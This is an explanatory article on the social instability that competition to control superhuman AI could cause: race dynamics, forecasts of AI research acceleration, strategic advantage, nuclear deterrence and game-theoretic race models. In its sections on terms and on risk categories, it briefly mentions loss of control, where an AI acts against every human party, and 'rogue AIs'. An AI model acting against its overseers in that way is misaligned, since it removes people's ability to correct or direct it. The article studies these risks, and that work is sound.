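# Social instability from competition to control superhuman AI, even among well-meaning developers

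## What is the danger, and what must a newcomer know first?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and many people in industry and government expect it to give great power to whoever controls it. That expectation could itself cause serious trouble. Companies may neglect safety to build it before their competitors, a government may try to seize the technology from the company that built it, states may threaten each other over it, and citizens who have no say in these decisions may turn against the people making them. All of this could happen before anyone knows what the technology can do, and even if everyone involved means well and the AI does exactly what its owners want.

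### The terms

"Superhuman AI" is another name for superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and says superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

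The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because AI could do the research that improves AI. Researchers call the resulting rapid rise in ability an intelligence explosion. An AI that writes good code helps engineers build a better AI, which then helps them more with the next one. AI might also speed up its own improvement by designing better computer chips and helping factories make more of them. Companies can also copy an AI, so the number of artificial researchers could grow along with their skill. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas pass slowly through procurement, production and everyday practice. This objection seems stronger against a sudden transformation of the economy than against a rapid improvement in software.

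Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Solving alignment would leave open the political question of whose intentions the system should follow. A perfectly aligned system that answered to one chief executive would do what that person wanted, whether or not anyone else agreed.

Control of AI is the power to decide what an AI system is for and what it does. People hold this power and can disagree over who should have it, as when a president and a chief executive both claim the right to instruct an obedient system. Loss of control is a separate case, in which the AI acts against the wishes of every human party. It then no longer matters much who had the right to instruct it.

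### The claim in four steps

1. Many people expect superhuman AI to give great power to whoever directs it.
2. No agreed rule says who may direct it.
3. Several parties therefore try to secure it for themselves or deny it to others.
4. Their struggle does damage even if every developer means well and the AI does what its controllers want.

Some leaders and advisers in the United States expect AI to bring great power. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Some writers go further and think that the first party to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power over all rivals to secure its preferred outcomes and keep doing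 so. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues instead that a nuclear state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But the expectation alone could cause instability. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

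The lack of an agreed rule is clearest between countries. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observes that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose rules that competitors accept, even if grudgingly, but no legitimate authority above states can do the same for them. Domestic rules for the strongest AI systems are also thin. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits are taking shape only slowly in the United States, and companies decide whether to let outside evaluators in. Company law establishes who owns an AI model but barely addresses whether a private owner may keep one that could be more powerful than a state.

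People won't necessarily fight. Parties who trusted each other might share the technology, and Rendall and colleagues say AGI could help them do so by monitoring arms control agreements, easing scarcity, and perhaps letting countries make binding commitments. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Whether the lack of a rule leads to a struggle therefore depends on how much the parties distrust each other and how much each thinks it would lose by coming second.

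Newcomers tend to be surprised that competition to control superhuman AI could cause social instability even when the developers mean well. Outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions, and even those who believe the intentions are good may want something different. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was already urging in 2004 that the builders of a powerful AI avoid giving other people a motive to fight over it.

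### Accidents, misuse and structure

When Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote their article, most people who discussed the risks of AI divided them into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people, who might fake a video to disrupt politics or turn a drone into a bomb. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last cause in a chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. They proposed that analysts also look at structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which people make decisions.

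To tell whether a risk is structural, one can imagine a single person behaving differently. Without the malicious user, the misuse doesn't happen, and with a more patient or skilled engineer, the accident becomes less likely. A structural risk stays about the same, because whoever takes that person's place will face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set off the slide.

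Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical illustration is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to bring the war about even though they worked as intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so leaders who mostly thought they were defending themselves had little time to find out what the others meant to do. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of how a structural cause would work than as evidence that one did. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a parallel with nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state to track its rival's submarines and missile launchers, the rival might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself and no AI took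 part in the fighting.

Competitive pressure can also make the technology itself less safe. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

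A struggle over who controls superhuman AI is a structural risk, unlike AI that escapes its makers or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) similarly classes malicious use as an intentional cause of catastrophe, an AI race as an environmental or structural one, accidents within organisations as accidental, and "rogue AIs" as internal to the technology.

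However, these dangers make each other worse. An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up, often neglecting safety, because it fears that another will get there first. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control among the three great dangers of such a race, along with war and being overtaken by a rival. It would therefore be a mistake to worry only about people or only about machines. Assuming for the sake of argument that the AI obeys is still useful, because it shows the problems that would remain after engineers had solved alignment.

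One weakness of the structural label is its breadth. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it to monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as well as to war. The label draws attention to incentives, but it isn't enough to predict who will clash with whom.

### The parties and their struggles

The developers are the few companies that train the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People connected to the same company may disagree about what it should do. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026, in a personal capacity, that there was a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones calls that timeline an outlier, but a board member who believes it may want very different things from an investor who has just bought shares in an AI company. Employees also have their own interests and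 moral views, and the companies need them.

Governments write the laws and command the police, but they depend on AI companies for the technology. Militaries want whatever their adversaries may have. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. The public in each country will live with the results but has the least information.

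Superhuman AI could lead to four struggles. Developers compete to build the most capable system. A developer and its government may disagree about what the system is for or who has the final say over it. States may fear that a rival is about to become unbeatable. And the public may come to see the people who control the technology, in companies or in government, as a threat to its livelihood or freedom.

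Rivalry between countries can also give companies an argument against regulation at home. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such an appeal is useful to a company that wants fewer rules, even if its chief executive sincerely believes it.

### How near superintelligence was in December 2026

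By December 2026 the people who measure AI broadly agreed that it was improving fast, but disagreed about how close it was to superintelligence. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually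 all tasks before 2028. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research work.

METR's measure of AI ability, the time horizon, is easy to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time, the fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where a and b are the numbers that best match that agent's record. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which this chance is one half. The best public models now reach 27 hours. This figure measures difficulty and doesn't mean that the AI works alone for 27 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than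 people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear criteria for success, and the people who set the human times had no more background than a new hire would.

The AI Futures forecast relies mainly on other evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a figure less than a 4% chance of appearing by November. In the model runs that matched METR's estimates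 for November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and could not determine why the old model had failed. Because one estimate moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back.

Naam's case rests on figures from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is far from a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations,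 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Yet the OpenAI figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, which hardly suggests stagnation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical check of METR's plot, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Some doublings are therefore harder than others, and some of the later ones may have been more impressive.

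The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. His view seems about right on the public evidence. Rapid gains on checkable tasks are well established, but the case for going from there to full automation within a year depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company.

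Few outsiders can check that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A company that fears a race has good reason to do this, but the redaction leaves other governments, companies and the public to guess how far ahead Anthropic is. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, so different parties will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A government may think it has a year to act if it believes the AI Futures forecast, or much longer if it believes Naam.

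## What would control of superhuman AI be worth?

How urgently a government acts also depends on what it thinks a rival would gain. The largest proposed gain is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as one that extends across all levers of power and lasts indefinitely. By this definition, a country that dominated world trade but could not keep a rival from invading a neighbour would not have a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not have one in the late 1940s either, when it alone had the atomic bomb, because its monopoly lasted only four years.

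A country cannot simply impose its will on a rival that can still destroy its cities. To meet the definition, it must first reduce the expected harm from retaliation (the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage) below the level its leaders would consider disastrous. If an attack left a nuclear-armed victim with a 5% chance of destroying five cities of a million people each, the expected toll would be 250,000 deaths, which few leaders would accept. According to Patell and Guest, the researcher Coates concludes that such technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even for a country that alone had powerful AI.

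People who take seriously the prospect of one party gaining dominance through superhuman AI usually point to a small research lead that keeps growing, new weapons, cyber attacks, economic growth that outpaces all rivals, and the defeat of nuclear deterrence. The growing lead matters most, because each of the others requires one party to stay well ahead long enough to use its advantage.

### How a small lead could grow

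Suppose two developers are identical except that one started three months earlier. If one unit of ability is a month's progress without AI help, then without that help the leader is always three units ahead. When the follower has worked for two years, the leader has 27 units and the follower has 24.

Now suppose that AI speeds up research and that better AI speeds it up more, so a developer with ability c advances 1 + c/12 units a month. A developer at 12 units works twice as fast as at the start, and one at 24 units three times as fast. Ability after t months is c = 12(e^(t/12) − 1), and the gap between developers widens over time.

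| Months since the follower started | Leader, no speed-up | Follower, no speed-up | Leader, growing speed-up | Follower, growing speed-up | Gap with speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 | 29.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 27 | 24 | 101.9 | 76.7 | 25.2 |

After two years the leader is ahead by about 25 units, more than two years of progress at the old pace. But the follower is on the same curve and still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. Compounding increases what the leader can do in those three months that the follower cannot. To turn this into a lasting advantage, the leader would have to use that time to do something irreversible, such as crippling the follower's research or building a defence the follower could never get through.

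The calendar gap does grow if only the leader has AI that speeds up research. The follower would then be at 24 units after two years and need another six and a half years to reach the leader's 102. A company could cause this by keeping its best models for its own staff.

Much depends on the strength of the feedback. If AI doubled the pace once and then gave no further speedup, the lead would grow to six units and stay there. If the pace doubled with every 12 units gained, the formula would give infinite ability after about 17 months. Real ability can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the formula, such as chip supply or the time experiments take, would have to slow progress first.

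### The evidence from Anthropic and Google

METR has published an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. It based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes the main result, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not cause the change.

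The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

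If the doubling is real, though, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of the old growth, doubling the total without compute growing any faster requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it on the same computers takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates a speed-up in labour of roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty.

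Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such polls are weak evidence, but a compounding lead would require this kind of rise from one model to the next. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

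Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole, and rated the risk of such a speed-up as low for now. AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

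Yet in the same week Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that at the end of November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited this self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. Research may have changed in two months, or the two men may have been describing useful help, while the safety report was about measurable effects on the whole process.

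The findings at the two companies are closer than they first appear. DeepMind's index was rising about 1.3 times as fast as before, and half a year of data is too little to distinguish a speed-up of that size from noise. That figure is also at the bottom of the range METR thought plausible for Anthropic, although the two indexes are not directly comparable. Most likely, AI has sped up research substantially at Anthropic and by less, or later, at Google.

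The compounding premise is therefore plausible but unproven. One year of faster progress could be a one-off doubling or the beginning of a curve like the one in the example. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but outsiders cannot examine its analysis because Anthropic redacted it. If one company keeps progressing faster than another, its lead would also grow in calendar time. Google could partly make up for slower progress by spending more, since its parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

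### New weapons, cyber attack and economic growth

A research lead gives someone power only if they can use it against a rival, and James Fearon doubts that this would be easy. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that if we may assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no limit to the threats we can imagine and no sensible policy for meeting them. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

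One such thing is turning a design into an army, which takes factories and trained soldiers as well as ideas. Fearon accepts that an early lead could matter on the battlefield, as drones did when Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh. He also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that once several states have such AI, it will favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground under fire.

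The most frightening weapons may also be poor tools of domination. Fearon thinks that if AI let anyone design a deadly and infectious pathogen, somebody among eight billion people would try it. This would make everyone less safe, including the leading state.

Cyber attack is a more promising route. Fearon suspects that if both sides could penetrate each other's military systems, commanders would lose confidence in any complicated operation, which might discourage war a little. But a state that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications would gain a great deal, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

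Fearon's argument most directly challenges economic growth as a route to dominance. Some writers expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Before 1945, an economy growing that fast would have let its owner outbuild and overrun anyone. Fearon's counterexample is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflict in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the stronger party tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

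North Korea can resist much stronger states partly because it has nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to doubt that AI would let one state dominate all the others. This reason applies much less to the many countries without nuclear weapons, some of which have no nuclear-armed ally either. A state with an enormous lead in AI might easily coerce those countries, and whoever directed the AI might gain great power over their fellow citizens. Either kind of power would make control of the AI worth fighting for.

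### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discussed three ways to stop a state from striking back after a nuclear attack. An attacker could destroy its rival's whole arsenal at once, cut communications between the rival's leaders and their nuclear forces, or build missile defences that the surviving weapons could not get through.

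Destroying the arsenal requires finding the submarines. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, pick out faint signals that people would miss, and coordinate underwater drones that patrol continuously. Winter-Levy thinks physics would still make the search extremely hard. It would cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the ocean is noisy while modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender can also jam sensors and play recordings of submarines as decoys. The attacker would need to destroy every submarine, since a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. With an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, an attacker would get all ten only about 60% of the time.

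Mobile missile launchers on land are more vulnerable. States already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. An AI trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But Lalwani points out that the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting or building decoy launchers.

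Disabling communications may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation, since an attacker could disrupt the network connections of a command bunker 700 metres underground, where missiles can't reach. Fearon would counter this by isolating nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks and giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. He also doubts that such an attack would do lasting damage, so the attacker would have to bomb the victim or overthrow its government before it restored its systems.

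A leak-proof missile defence would be hard to build because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and decoys multiply the targets that a defender must track. Even a perfect defence would stop only missiles. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

The sceptics' best argument against all of these schemes is that no one can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, so no one can know how likely it is to work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese warhead, or would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it. American leaders did not use their early monopoly on the bomb to attack the Soviet Union, in part because they expected the public to reject such an attack.

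This reasoning is persuasive for a well-prepared nuclear state that has time to react, but weaker if AI advances faster than states can adapt. Winter-Levy concedes that this could leave states dangerously vulnerable for a time, and that some of the relevant improvements would be hard to see. Rivals would notice a state filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice it using AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects. He also grants that AI might invent methods nobody can now anticipate. Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, if one side acquires it first. Sceptics and those who expect AI to make one country dominant probably disagree mainly about how much weight to give such unknowns, and no experiment can settle that in advance.

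### How long a lead would last

Even a real advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Because a lead compounds, stealing the leader's model becomes more rewarding over time. In the example above, a follower who stole it after one year would immediately gain about nine units, and after two years about 25. The thief would also get the leader's faster pace of research if it had the computers to run the model, but many may not. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%, so a model stolen from an American developer would have fewer machines to run on in China. Knowledge can also leak without theft, which Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were meant to prevent.

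The leader may also be slow to put its AI to use. Armies and ministries have to test new systems, rewrite doctrine and retrain people. Winter-Levy expects that work to take much longer than the breakthrough, especially for an operation with thousands of steps and no room for error. If so, a three-month lead would probably end before a military could make much use of it. A lead of several years might last long enough, as might a lead in software that needs little new equipment, such as tools for cyber attack.

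### Why belief is enough to start a struggle

Even if the sceptics are right, a rival government has to decide what to do before it knows that. Patell and Guest identify three things a rival of the United States might be unsure of: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose a government puts these chances at 40%, 50% and 25%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives a 5% chance of losing its independence. Although the government doubts every step, it still has reason to spend heavily on its own AI, steal American AI, or perhaps consider a preventive attack.

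Outsiders are also likely to get the facts wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. A foreign intelligence service that learns this has good reason to wonder what else the company is withholding. Rivals may also see a company as an arm of its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

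The sceptics' reassurance relies on threatened states taking countermeasures, such as hiding warheads or building more submarines, which would frighten their neighbours in turn. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence could also be dangerous, and gives an example from before the current AI race. Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, even though that defence has never come close to being able to stop every missile.

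## Why would careful developers still race?

Many of the people building the strongest AI say they want to go more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies should slow AI development until safety research and public institutions catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for it. But as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company has reason to fear that a rival will overtake it.

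Economists and philosophers study this problem with game theory. They list each party's options, work out how good each combination of choices would be for each party, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and in several models an AI race can end in a bad equilibrium even if every developer fears a disaster.

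### A race between teams that all fear disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
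- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. No team in the model wants a disaster or is reckless by nature.

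Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

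If the leader is any more careful than this, the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes. The leader then trims its own precautions to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on until the leader's safety has fallen to d/e. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader ends up at the smaller of 1 and d/e, which is the formula in the paper. For a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower | Value to follower if the leader could safely take every precaution |
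|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a follower facing a fully careful leader can get almost 0.8 by overtaking and 0.5 by holding back, so it overtakes. When the leader's safety has dropped to 0.6, overtaking is still better for the follower, at 0.4 against 0.3. When the leader's safety reaches 0.4, the two options are worth the same and the developers stop cutting safety. By then the leader's prospects have fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2, so competing has left both worse off.

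The lead has to be large compared with the score a developer gives up by taking precautions. Taking every precaution lowers the score by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that loss. If researchers reduced the loss, the same lead would allow more safety.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

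With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When all teams know one another's capabilities, safety is d/e, where d is the gap between the top two.

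The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

It is always safest if teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing that the race is close gives a team a particular reason to take risks, which it wouldn't have if it couldn't tell whether a rival was just ahead. But the last row shows that if teams know their own capability, it can be safer for them to know everyone else's too, provided that enmity is low and skill matters little.

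More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information seems to favour secrecy, such as Anthropic's redaction of evidence about its own progress, but Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, two profit-seeking companies continuously choose their speed and can respond to each other. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to cheat on a slowdown. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to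 the present race, because AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### What good intentions change

In this model, a team can have high enmity toward a rival without hating it, because it cares about others and sincerely believes the rival would use superhuman AI to oppress them. Good intentions make the race safer only to the extent that each team thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as good as its own.

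Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in their two-team formula, d/e, comes from the follower's decision. The leader's good will therefore doesn't affect the result. A leader with no enmity, facing a follower with an enmity of 0.5, would still end up with a safety of 0.4. Whenever the follower overtakes, the leader can regain first place while being 0.2 safer than the follower. Each cut the leader makes to its own safety thus reduces the immediate risk of disaster and looks responsible. A leader who didn't mind who won would do better to let the follower win with a safety of almost 0.8, but only if the follower could rely on the leader not to retake first place.

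In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a longer race in which two states can wait until they understand a technology better. More enmity never reduced the risk. The effect of a close race depended on how hostile the rivals were. If they were bitter enemies, a capable state slightly behind was more dangerous than one that had caught up, since cutting corners was its best hope of winning. States that were far behind tended to give up. Making a risky technology a little safer could also backfire, because states might then deploy versions they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

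An experiment gives some support to the worry about states that are behind. In its game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but adds to their risk of losing all their earnings. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushes players towards unsafe development. Its analysis of players who always make the same choice found that only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 51%, and only safe play when it is above 92%. Either can persist in between. In this game, though, the risk falls only on the company that takes it, whereas an AI disaster could harm others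 too.

Good intentions might also mean counting the harm that one's own haste does to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this from the desire to win. In its model, three companies get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they use for research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and because each wants the commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk, but averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for 65%. A company that took full account of the danger to its rivals but still wanted to win would therefore still race, though less. If only one company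 slowed down, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. His result therefore shows how much the companies must want to win to explain such a race, but it isn't independent evidence that they want to win that much. If he is right, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the companies down, because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

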